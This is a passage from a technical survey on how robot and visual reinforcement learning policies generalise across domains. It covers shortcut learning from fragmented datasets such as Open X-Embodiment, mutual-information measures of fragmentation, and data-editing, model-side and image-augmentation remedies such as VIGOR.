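Arm pose also gives incomplete information about the hidden state. Before the gripper touches the mug, the arm may be in the same pose whether the mug is on the left or the right, so the poses alone can't rule out a false match. Cheng and colleagues address only differences in appearance, mainly for slow grasping tasks, and leave differences in dynamics to future work.

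The choice of matching loss also affects the result. *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning* (2024) trains one policy on demonstrations from different domains and uses MMD to bring the domains' representations together. Replacing MMD with a loss based on a domain classifier could scatter the states across the representation space and lose the structure the policy had learned from the demonstrations.

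Recent work on real robots gives reasons to align representations less. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a small network could identify the domain with almost 100% accuracy from the representations of policies trained on mixed data, even though those representations looked well aligned when plotted in a few dimensions. Adding a penalty for imperfect alignment made the policies less successful.

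The same study compared simulated domains that differed in appearance, physics or both. When only the physics differed, better alignment could coincide with lower success. On one task, policies did worse when only the physics differed than when both physics and appearance did. This is probably because a visible difference lets the policy recognise which physics applies and adjust its actions. Cheng and colleagues' success with alignment is consistent with this, since they chose tasks in which the domains differed mainly in appearance.

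Corresponding states are hard to find even in very large datasets. *AtomEgo* (2026) trains robot models on recordings of robots and recordings from cameras worn by people. It uses optimal transport to align the two, but only on data that the team collected from people and robots performing the same tasks. Matching human and robot data is so rare in the full collection that random batches would seldom contain enough of it.

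## Robot datasets: when the training sources barely overlap

Corresponding states are rare in large robot datasets because many laboratories recorded the parts separately, each with its own robot, cameras, objects and tasks. Engineers use the best-known of these collections, Open X-Embodiment, to train generalist robot policies, which are meant to carry out many tasks on many robots. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that these policies often struggle outside their training data. The domain generalisation argument suggests that they should cope well with a new domain, because they have dozens to learn from if each sub-dataset counts as one. Xing, Luo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way the sub-datasets differ.

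These policies learn by imitation, copying the actions in recorded demonstrations without receiving any reward. The conclusions about misleading cues should also apply to reinforcement learning, because if a cue always indicates the right task in training, a policy that depends on it can earn the full reward as easily as it can match the demonstrations. The advice on collecting data applies less directly. People collecting demonstrations can decide in advance which objects appear in front of which cameras, but a reinforcement learning agent also creates differences between domains by visiting different states in each.

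### A spoon, a towel and a coke can

Most generalist policies are vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions. When Xing and colleagues instructed policies to put a spoon on a towel, the policies picked up a coke can instead, which was a task from another sub-dataset. A policy can make this mistake if it has learned to recognise a sub-dataset from the scene and then do what the robot usually did there. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that are irrelevant to the task but predict the right action in training.

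The make-up of Open X-Embodiment encourages such shortcuts. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets share any task. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. A dataset like this is fragmented, meaning that its parts are narrow and barely overlap, so knowing which part an example comes from reveals a good deal about its task.

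Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. CMU Stretch divides into separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people's activity changed the background at the same times as the robot changed tasks, so a model can identify the task from the background. Language Table also divides into clusters because its lighting changed only occasionally, but these clusters do not create a shortcut because the lighting was unrelated to the task.

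### Diversity and disparity

Xing and colleagues measure two properties of a pooled dataset. Diversity is how much the examples within each sub-dataset vary, and disparity is how far apart the sub-datasets are. Both measures turn examples into feature vectors and score the similarity of two vectors $z$ and $z'$ as

$$e^{-t\|z-z'\|^2}.$$

Diversity is high if pairs from the same sub-dataset tend to have low scores, and disparity is high if pairs from different sub-datasets tend to have low scores. The number $t$ acts as a soft threshold on distance. With $t=2$, for example, vectors 0.5 apart score 0.61, while vectors 2 apart score 0.0003 and count as entirely different.

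They used these measures to compare Open X-Embodiment with ten large image collections, including ImageNet and COCO. They conclude that the robot data have too little diversity within sub-datasets and too much disparity between them. The visual analysis mostly covers features that are irrelevant to the task. It is less complete for features the robot needs, such as object positions and possible grips, because measuring their variety would have required far more annotation.

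### Fragmentation in bits

These properties create a spurious correlation, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a pool consists of two equally large sub-datasets. Let $s$ be a task-relevant factor, such as the target object, and $\eta$ an irrelevant one, such as the camera viewpoint. The sub-datasets share no objects or viewpoints, but within each one the object and the viewpoint are independent.

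The entropy $H$ of a factor is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. In the pool, one bit identifies the sub-dataset, and the rest specify the value within it:

$$H(s)=\tfrac12\big(H(s_1)+H(s_2)\big)+1,\qquad H(\eta)=\tfrac12\big(H(\eta_1)+H(\eta_2)\big)+1.$$

The subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. The mutual information $I(s;\eta)$ is the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other. It is zero within each sub-dataset, where the factors are independent. In the pool it is exactly 1, because the viewpoint identifies the sub-dataset but gives no further information about the object.

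Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies. With $C=H(s_1)+H(s_2)+H(\eta_1)+H(\eta_2)$, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I=\frac{2\,I(s;\eta)}{H(s)+H(\eta)}=\frac{2}{C/2+2}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, all four entropies are zero, so $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$. The viewpoint then reveals the object completely. If each has two equally likely objects and two equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 1 bit, so $C=4$ and $\bar I=0.5$.

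Now add a third object to the first case, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the pool has four equally common combinations. The first object makes up a quarter of the data, the second another quarter and the third a half, which gives $H(s)=1.5$. The two viewpoints are equally common, so $H(\eta)=1$, and specifying both factors takes 2 bits. The mutual information is therefore $1.5+1-2=0.5$, and

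$$\bar I=\frac{2\times0.5}{1.5+1}=0.4.$$

| Training data | Mutual information (bits) | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| One object and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset | 1 | 1 |
| Two objects and two viewpoints in each | 1 | 0.5 |
| First case, plus a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Greater diversity within the sub-datasets makes the information from the viewpoint a smaller share of the total without changing its amount, whereas adding the third object halves the amount.

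The same reasoning shows why more sub-datasets may not help. If $m$ equally large sub-datasets have nothing in common, knowing the viewpoint gives $\log_2 m$ bits of information about the object. If each has two objects and two viewpoints, the normalised value is $\log_2 m/(1+\log_2 m)$, which rises from 0.5 with two sub-datasets to 0.75 with eight. Xing and colleagues likewise warn that adding data fragmented in the same way can make generalisation worse.

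They also derive an upper limit for sub-datasets that partly overlap:

$$\bar I\le\frac{4-O}{C+4-O}.$$

Here $O$ is the sum, over both sub-datasets, of the fraction of data with shared objects and the fraction with shared viewpoints. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. If the data from each viewpoint form a sub-dataset, the third object makes up half of each, so $O=1$, $C=2$ and the limit is 0.6, compared with the true value of 0.4.

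The derivation works if the shared objects and viewpoints are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose instead that both contain the same two objects and two viewpoints, but 99% of the examples in the first show a banana and 99% come from the left camera. In the second, 99% show a watermelon and 99% come from the right camera. The formula gives a limit of 0 because the overlap is complete, but the true value is 0.86. A few shared examples therefore do little to remove the correlation between object and viewpoint.

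### Why distance matters

How different two viewpoints look affects training, even though it doesn't change the mutual information. Xing and colleagues show this with a linear model trained by gradient descent. At the start of training, the gradient for each factor is proportional to the factor's covariance with the correct action, and this covariance grows as the sub-datasets move apart on that factor.

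For example, let the correct action $y$ be 1 in one sub-dataset and −1 in the other, and represent the object by the number $y$ and the viewpoint by $3y$. Either factor alone predicts the action. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the viewpoint's weight three times as fast and ends with weights of 0.1 for the object and 0.3 for the viewpoint. Nine tenths of the prediction comes from the viewpoint. If the engineers swap the cameras, the model predicts −0.8 when the correct answer is 1.

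Robot policies are not linear, so this is only a guide to their behavior. It suggests that a policy is more likely to learn the shortcut when the sub-datasets look very different but the objects or their positions differ only slightly.

### Swapping viewpoints in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these predictions in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In each of ten tasks, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction named the starting place. The two sub-datasets each had their own bowl positions and their own range of camera angles. The camera ranges were swapped at test time, so a policy that relied on the angle would reach for the wrong place.

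They trained three models: Diffusion Policy, which receives only images; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model with under a billion parameters; and π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. People watched videos of the tests and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for unclear behaviour and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, even a failed one. The average score is called the shortcut degree.

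Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three models rely less on the shortcut. Interleaving the two sets of bowl positions instead of keeping them apart also helped. Adding more positions to each sub-dataset helped the other two models but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues think Diffusion Policy could not identify which part of the image mattered because it received no instruction.

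As the training data improved, every model went from no success with swapped angles to some success. The shortcut weakened first, so at one stage a policy attempted the right task but still failed, an improvement that the success rate alone would not have shown. Xing and colleagues chose the angles to capture the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiment shows that diversity and disparity can determine the outcome, but not how often they do in real datasets.

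Increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 cut MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests to zero when each task had its own viewpoint, because the viewpoint then fully identified the task. If ten equally common tasks are divided evenly between two viewpoints, the viewpoint provides 1 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the task, and the formula gives a normalised value of 0.46. With a separate viewpoint for each task, the viewpoint provides all 3.32 bits and the value is 1.

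### A third object on a real arm

The real-arm experiment closely matches the first worked example. Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag there, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time, so the model could tell which one to pick up only from the instruction or the camera view. They trained π0 on these demonstrations and tested it with the cameras swapped.

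They then tried two remedies. First, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, as what they call a "bridge" between the sub-datasets. Second, they used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single image, to create the other camera's view of every image in the original data.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
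| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object eliminated the shortcut, even though the training data still showed the arm picking up each bag from only one of the two cameras. This suggests that bridging data need not include every combination of object and camera, which is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of old recordings. But the bridging data also increased the total number of demonstrations. Adding the same number of demonstrations without a bridge would have shown how much of the gain came from the bridge.

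The added data also leave a shortcut. A policy could follow the instruction when it names the third object and otherwise choose the bag according to the camera. It would fit every demonstration and still fail when the cameras are swapped. The third object forces the policy to use the instruction for some decisions, and π0 then used it for the others too. Premise 4, that training finds the invariant solution, held here, but the data did not guarantee it.

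The results also show a limit of the formula. With a synthetic counterpart for every image, each bag is the target equally often from each camera, so the mutual information is zero, compared with 0.4 on the normalised scale for the bridging object. The synthetic views still did worse, scoring 0.55 against 0.75. This could be because errors in the generated images revealed which camera took the original picture, but with ten trials for each swapped combination, the difference could also be chance.

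### Swapping objects between images

Engineers can also edit the objects in existing recordings. Xing and colleagues cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted in an object from another sub-dataset. They then put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. They tested this on the real arm and in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates two parts of Open X-Embodiment. The real demonstrations showed either a banana on a yellow tablecloth, filmed by the left camera, or a watermelon on a bare table, filmed by the right camera.

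Without the edited images, π0 had a shortcut degree of 0.8 on the real arm and 1.0 in simulation, which means it never followed the instruction in the new combinations there. Object swapping reduced the shortcut in both settings, to about a quarter on the real arm. Xing and colleagues focused on shortcuts instead of task success here because their editing was too imprecise.

Besides the swapping, the number of fruits also changed. The original real demonstrations showed one fruit at a time, while the edited images and the tests showed two. The unedited data had therefore never required the policy to choose between objects, so adding a second fruit as a distractor may account for some of the improvement.

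Pasting a watermelon over a banana also leaves the recorded movement unchanged, even though the two fruits need different grips. Later work addresses this more. *Pose6DAug* (2026), for example, tries to make swaps physically plausible from several camera views, and compares its method with one that keeps an altered movement only if it completes the task with the new object in a simulator.

### How fragmentation breaks premise 3

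Premise 3 requires the irrelevant features and the domain label to carry no information about the task-relevant features. Fragmentation violates this premise even if the object and viewpoint are independent within every sub-dataset, because the viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset, which in turn reveals which objects are likely. A policy can use this link without receiving a domain label, because it can infer the label from the image.

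Premise 2 can hold at the same time. The camera position differs between sub-datasets, whereas the coin in CoinRun stays at the end of every training level. However, the task changes whenever the camera position does.

The earlier invariance methods would not solve the problem. Alignment would tend to make the encoder discard the target object along with the viewpoint, just as it would discard the mug's position if the mug stood in a different place in each room. Invariant risk minimisation can detect a changing correlation only if the same feature value appears in more than one domain. If every viewpoint occurs in only one sub-dataset, a representation that includes the viewpoint meets the constraint automatically. Sharing objects or viewpoints across sub-datasets makes the comparison possible.

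### Coloured rooms in reinforcement learning

An earlier experiment with reinforcement learning produced the same kind of failure. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) trained an agent to find one of nine objects, such as a fridge or a bed, in simulated houses. Three of the objects were in kitchens, three in bedrooms and three in living rooms. In all 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue.

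If each type of room counts as a sub-dataset, the wall colour reveals the type of room, which provides 1.58 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the target object. The normalised value is about 0.67. The agent learned to search for the colour that went with the target's room, and its success rate fell by 69% in new houses with different wall colours. The colours were almost certainly the cause, because Hoftijzer and colleagues had kept the houses otherwise much alike by giving each type of object a single appearance and removing windows and wall decorations.

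The agent collected its own data and could walk through every room, but this did not help because no training house had a kitchen with green walls. An agent can sometimes correct an imbalance that its own behaviour created, but it cannot create combinations that its training environments lack.

Hoftijzer and colleagues reduced the fall to 23% without repainting the houses. Their agent used CLIP, a model that gives a picture and its description similar representations. They subtracted the representation of one phrase, such as "green wall", from that of another, such as "blue wall", and added the difference to the agent's representation of the scene. They made a random change like this at each step, so that colour became a less reliable cue. The method needs no new images, but someone has to know which cue to describe, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for this cue.

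### Instructions the policy can ignore

Vision-language-action models can learn a shortcut even from a single well-organised dataset if the scene reveals the instruction. *APT* (2026) gives the example of a picture with a drawer in it, where the instruction is very likely to be about opening or closing the drawer. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The most that the instruction can reduce the training loss is

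$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\ \le\ H(\ell\mid v).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If it is close to zero, a policy that ignores language can fit the demonstrations almost as well as one that uses it.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes a way to measure this before training a policy. A classifier learns to predict the instruction from one randomly chosen frame. On LIBERO, the remaining uncertainty about the instruction was extremely low, so the image alone was enough to predict it. The uncertainty was much higher on a pick-and-place dataset that the researchers designed.

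Removing the instructions can have very little effect on benchmark scores. In *LangForce* (2026), a model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model with them. A policy can therefore do about as well as other policies on familiar scenes without learning to follow instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses a better test, which keeps the scene the same, gives the policy different instructions that could all be carried out there, and checks whether its actions change.

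### Changing the model instead of the data

Xing and colleagues studied remedies that change the data and left changes to the model for later work. Several teams have since proposed model changes.

Some of these teams change the order in which the model learns. *APT* attributes the shortcut partly to training a pretrained vision-language model jointly with a randomly initialized action module, so it pretrains the action module first. *LA4VLA* (2026) removes images from the first stage. The policy learns to predict movements from the instruction and the robot's own joint readings, so it cannot use a visual shortcut while it learns what the words mean. The shortcut becomes available again when the policy later learns from images, so the method relies on the earlier learning persisting.

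Other methods compare two predictions. *CofactVLA* (2026) runs the model with and without the instruction. The prediction without the instruction estimates what the robot would do based on the scene alone, and is used to isolate the instruction's contribution. The method also removes a dominant source of bias from the visual features. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Xing's, compares the action probabilities for the original image with those for an image in which the relevant object is masked. If an action is just as likely when the object is hidden, it was probably based on the background, so the method gives more weight to actions that depend on the object.

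The contrastive method needs no further training or access to the model's weights, and it improved three openly available policies, OpenVLA, Octo and π0, in simulation and on real robots. But it requires knowing which object to mask. If the policy has learned to follow the wrong object, hiding that object would not be enough to make it follow the right one.

A third approach changes the representation. In the experiment on robots with swapped viewpoints described earlier, Gerigk and colleagues found that pretrained models trained on the same dataset varied substantially in their susceptibility to shortcuts, so fragmentation alone does not determine how susceptible a model is. They blocked attention to parts of the image and traced the effect to early layers of the network, where visual cues push the planned action towards the shortcut. In some models, later layers correct the action to match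 the instruction.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, the policy predicts a representation of what will happen next, using an encoder trained to ignore changes in camera and appearance. It succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the visual conditions. This is a large gain of 11.4 percentage points over the best alternative, though nearly a third of attempts still failed.

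These methods add information that a fragmented dataset lacks. Comparing predictions with and without the instruction, for example, assumes that the instruction should take priority over the scene. That is reasonable for a robot that follows instructions, but an agent that acts only from images receives no instruction, so its designers would have to specify in some other way which parts of the image matter.

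### Repairing larger datasets

It is still unclear how well the data remedies work on a full-sized collection. Xing and colleagues tested them on small datasets, and point out that editing millions of recordings would be expensive and could introduce errors. They also did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment dataset, so engineers can't yet tell which links to remove first. Their real-world tests covered few tasks and one type of robot arm.

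*OXE-AugE* (2025) addresses part of the problem of scale by replacing the robot in the images of 16 widely used datasets from the collection with other robots. This produces more than 4.4 million recordings with nine types of robot. Further training on these data raised the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 by up to 45% on combinations of robot and gripper that were new to them. Swapping the robots breaks the link between a robot's appearance and its tasks, but each task keeps its original objects and setting. The edited images also don't always show correctly whether the robot is in front of an object or behind it.

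Adding synthetic data does not always help, and Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that carelessly mixing it with real data can corrupt what the policy learns. Another option is to use each sub-dataset differently. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a system that trains a classifier for each of 48 sub-datasets to distinguish its recordings from demonstrations of the target task. The classifier's results determine how the sub-dataset is used in training. This can limit the influence of unsuitable data, but it does not supply missing combinations of object and viewpoint.

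For new data, Xing and colleagues recommend fixing some factors and varying the others systematically. They note that the developers of two leading policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data in this more controlled way. That fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence because these policies differ from earlier ones in many other respects. Fixing a factor also has a drawback. If every laboratory used the same camera position, policies could no longer infer the task from it, but premise 2 would fail for any robot with its camera somewhere else.

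## Training in one environment with altered images

Engineers with a single room and a single camera position can create variation by altering the training images. They change features they judge irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall, so they don't need several natural domains that differ in those features. However, they can't use the data to check whether the features are in fact irrelevant.

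### Changing the picture but not the state

There are two main ways to alter the images. In domain randomisation, a simulator picks a new appearance for the environment at random at the start of each episode, and the agent sees that appearance as it acts. In image augmentation, the agent acts in an unaltered environment and the training program alters the images afterwards, for example by shifting them a few pixels, changing their colours or blending them with unrelated photographs. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues note in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that earlier teams used domain randomisation to move policies from simulation to real robots with little or no real data.

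Augmentation satisfies premise 3 by construction. Suppose a stored image shows the mug on the left in front of a red wall. The program can recolour the wall blue or green, and the mug stays on the left in every copy. If the program chooses the alteration $g$ without regard to the state $s$, then

$$p(s\mid g)=p(s),$$

whatever policy collected the images. Held mugs can't be more common in front of blue walls than green ones, because both sets of pictures come from the same frames. Han and colleagues had to replay actions in every domain to achieve this. The altered copies also supply the evidence that MISA lacked when it trained on a single background.

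Domain randomisation guarantees less, because the policy receives the wall colour while it acts. The simulator draws the colour independently of the mug's starting position, but the policy may still visit different states when the colour differs.

### One appearance for acting, many for the encoder

Slaoui and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent act in only one appearance. During training, they compare each image $x$ with an altered image $g(x)$ of the same state, and penalise the difference between the two representations:

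$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{RL}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\,\mathbb E_{g}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi(g(x))\big\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\phi$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The penalty compares pairs of images, not whole distributions, so it never pushes $\phi$ for a picture of a held mug towards $\phi$ for a picture of an empty gripper.

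A theorem motivates the penalty. Let $K$ limit how fast the policy's action probabilities change as the picture changes, and let $\|g_1-g_2\|$ be the largest difference between two altered versions of the same image. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the returns $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ under the two appearances satisfy

$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\ \le\ \frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|g_1-g_2\|.$$

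With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is $20{,}000\,K\|g_1-g_2\|$. Returns can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if $K\|g_1-g_2\|$ is below 0.01, meaning the new appearance shifts the action probabilities by less than one percentage point. The theorem gives a reason to prefer a lower $K$, but it guarantees little for most trained policies.

The experiments are more persuasive. In the first, agents learned from images to balance a pole on a cart, with altered backgrounds covering either an eighth or half of all possible colours. The regularised agent acted only in front of a white background. Over ten training runs, it learned about as fast as an agent without the penalty, whichever range of colours the penalty used. An agent trained with ordinary domain randomisation learned more slowly on the smaller range and performed worse on the larger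 one.

The randomised agent's returns also varied greatly between colours, and it represented the same state differently against different backgrounds. Premise 4 is meant to exclude this divided solution. The penalty directly made an agent ignore colour, which training on many colours did not do.

In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, agents trained with domain randomisation failed to learn the task. The regularised agents learned it and coped with the altered backgrounds, where a larger $\lambda$ gave better results. In both games, however, the test colours came from the same range as the alterations in training, so the results don't show that the agents would ignore a new kind of change.

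### Dividing the representation

Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *Environment Agnostic Representation for Visual Reinforcement learning*, divide the representation into an environment-agnostic part $c$, which goes to the policy, and an environment-specific part $d$. MISA made a similar division but used natural domains and a domain classifier. Choi and colleagues instead take two successive frames from one environment and alter each differently.

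Let $f_t$ be the encoding of the first frame under the first alteration, and $f_{t+1}$ the encoding of the second frame under the second. A further network layer extracts $c_t$ from $f_t$, and $d_t=f_t-c_t$ is whatever remains. One loss pushes the two parts to be unrelated by penalising the cosine of the angle between them. Another exchanges the specific parts:

$$\big\|c_t+d_{t+1}-f'_t\big\|^2+\big\|c_{t+1}+d_t-f'_{t+1}\big\|^2,$$

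where $f'$ is the encoding of the same frame under the other alteration. For example, if the first frame has changed colours and the second has a random box over it, then the agnostic part of the first plus the specific part of the second should match the encoding of the first frame with a box.

Several divisions can satisfy these two losses, which may make training unstable. A third loss therefore requires the agnostic part and the agent's action to predict the next agnostic part. The action affects the robot's pose but not the background.

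The agents trained without visual changes in the simulator and were then tested on the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark, which changes the colours in standard control tasks or puts videos behind the robot. The table shows returns averaged over eight tasks, each with a maximum return of 1,000. VAI is an earlier method meant to mask everything except the foreground.

| Method | New colours | Video backgrounds |
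|---|---|---|
| SAC | 505 | 497 |
| SAC with domain randomisation over 100 colours | 509 | 470 |
| VAI | 775 | 679 |
| Choi and colleagues | 828 | 773 |

Domain randomisation scored lower than plain SAC on four of the eight tasks with new colours and on five with videos. Training on a hundred colours doesn't prepare an agent for a moving background, but the results with new colours suggest that the training itself was also a problem, as Slaoui and colleagues had found. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the comparison is less controlled than if one team had run them all.

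All three losses contributed. On a task where a two-legged robot walks, SAC's return with new colours was 412. Adding only the loss that separates the two parts raised the return to 799, with a standard deviation of 134 between runs. Using all three losses raised it to 922, with a standard deviation of 37.

Choi and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to close a drawer in a scene with a grid texture. SAC succeeded every time with that texture but never with five of six new textures. Their method succeeded in 70% to 98% of attempts with those five.

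### VIGOR and consistent predictions

A strange background can cause errors in a second way when an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions. TD-MPC2, for example, learns how actions change the representation. At each step it predicts the results of many possible action sequences and takes the first action of the best one. If the background distorts the first representation, the error carries over into every later prediction.

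Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, address this by requiring the predictions to be consistent as well. They describe their agents as trained on clean observations. That is true of the simulator, but the training program still alters the images it stores. For each batch of short sequences, it does the following:

1. Shift every image by up to four pixels.
2. Blend the first image of half of the sequences with a random photograph of a place, giving the two equal weight.
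3. Encode the first image of each sequence and use the recorded actions to predict the next three representations.
4. Compare each prediction with the encoding of the real later image, shifted but without a photograph.

With $d$ for the learned dynamics model, $\hat z$ for a predicted representation and $z^w$ for the encoding of a shifted image, the loss is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{3}\big\|\hat z_{t+h}-z^w_{t+h}\big\|^2,\qquad \hat z_{t+h}=d(\hat z_{t+h-1},a_{t+h-1}),$$

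apart from weights that reduce the influence of later steps. A sequence that begins with a blended image must therefore lead to the same predicted future as an unblended one. A second loss resembles the penalty of Slaoui and colleagues. It matches the encodings of each frame with and without a photograph, so that training on the predictions does not distort the encoder.

Park and colleagues compared VIGOR with eight earlier methods on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four from Robosuite, which simulates robot arms. Each result covers ten training runs. The tests changed colours, backgrounds, lighting and camera position. The table includes SRM, the strongest earlier method, which replaces random parts of an image's frequency content with noise. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results, so a few very good runs can't dominate it.

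| Method | Control Suite, mean return | Robosuite, mean return | Robosuite, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 | 1.7 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 | 30.1 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 | 58.7 |

VIGOR had the highest mean on all ten tasks, but its lead was sometimes tiny. On the cart-pole task, it scored 746.0 and SRM scored 745.7. On Robosuite, VIGOR's mean return was 43.6% above SRM's, but its interquartile mean was only 16.2% above, and the confidence intervals for the interquartile mean overlap. Much of the gain in the mean therefore came from the best results. VIGOR still performed poorly on the harder tasks, with a return of 15.5 for placing a nut on a peg, compared with 332.6 for inserting a peg in a hole.

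The gain over TD-MPC2, on which VIGOR builds, is much clearer. VIGOR took about as many environment steps to learn as TD-MPC2, but more computing time. Adding the same losses to DreamerV3, a planning model with a different design, raised its mean return from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite.

Park and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method, using two tasks from each benchmark.

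| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| No consistency loss on predictions | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| No matching of encodings | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Neither loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |
| Shifts only, no photographs | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Photographs in every sequence | 516.0 | 188.6 |

On Robosuite, removing the loss on predictions hurt performance far more than removing the loss on encodings, which supports the claim that errors build up during planning. More alteration is not always better, as the last row shows: agents trained with a photograph over the first image of every sequence did worse on the Control Suite than agents that saw no photographs.

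Park and colleagues conclude that the consistency losses, not the choice of alteration, make VIGOR robust, because it still did well when they replaced the photographs with SRM's noise or with random filters that change colours and textures. But the version with random filters did much worse with video backgrounds. On the hardest of those backgrounds, the full method also did worse than SimGRL, an earlier method whose training adds other images to the background. So even with the consistency losses, what an agent learns to ignore still depends on the alterations used in training.

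### What drives the gap between training and test

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, bound the difference between a policy's returns in a clean training environment and in a test environment with visual changes. They allow the starting states to differ by up to $\epsilon$ and the dynamics by up to $\zeta$. The visual change moves the representation of any state by at most $\varrho$. For an episode that ends at step $T$,

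$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \lambda\epsilon\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\gamma\nu)^t\;+\;\lambda\zeta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu^t-1}{\nu-1}\;+\;L\,\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The constant $\nu$ limits how much a small difference between two states can grow in one step, while $\lambda$ and $L$ depend on how sharply the reward and the policy respond to changes. Further terms account for the limited number of training episodes and shrink as that number grows.

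Lyu and colleagues emphasise $\varrho$ because the designer of an agent can reduce it, whereas $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ depend on the physical system. All the pairwise penalties described above are meant to reduce $\varrho$. But they reduce the distance for the alterations used in training, while $\varrho$ refers to the changes at test time, so premise 2 is still necessary.

The bound also shows that altered images can do little about physical differences. In an episode of 100 steps with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda$ and $L$ set to 1, a representation difference of 0.01 adds at most 0.63 to the gap. But if differences between states can grow by 10% per step, a starting difference of 0.01 can add as much as 567, far more than any possible return if rewards are at most 1.

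However, this derivation understates the effect of the visual change. It compares the actions with and without the change along the same sequence of states, but in a real episode a different action leads to different later states. The bound of Slaoui and colleagues accounts for this drift, which is why it contains $(1-\gamma)^2$ where this one has $1-\gamma$.

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on six existing methods by changing the colours or background of recorded episodes. Representations and actions usually changed less in the methods known to generalise well. One of these methods, PIE-G, uses an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, so altering the agent's own images is not the only way to reduce $\varrho$. The results are consistent with the theory but can't establish cause, since the six methods differ in many other ways. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good performance,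 because an agent that ignores its images entirely has no gap.

### When the alteration removes something relevant

Suppose the arm has to lift red mugs and leave blue ones, and the training program recolours everything in the picture. A red mug recoloured blue looks like a real blue mug. An encoder that gives every image the same representation as its altered copies must also represent red and blue mugs identically, so the policy has to treat them alike. Premise 3 holds, but premise 1 fails. Increasing the weight of the penalty would make this worse.

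The engineers can avoid the problem by recolouring only the background, as Slaoui and colleagues did, but they must first know that the mug's colour matters. Recolouring would not help in CoinRun, because the coin would still be beside the end wall in every level.

### New textures, cameras and roads

In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) changed the floors, backgrounds, robot colours, lighting and camera positions in Control Suite tasks but kept the dynamics the same. Agents trained on the standard appearance lost between 74% and 100% of their return in the altered versions. One of the three methods used random cropping, and its return on the walking task fell from 919 to 28.

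The agents had the most trouble with changes in textures and scenery, but could adapt to subtle changes in lighting and camera position. Cropping may help with small camera movements because it shifts the whole picture, but it leaves the textures unchanged. Alterations that also changed colours gave better results.

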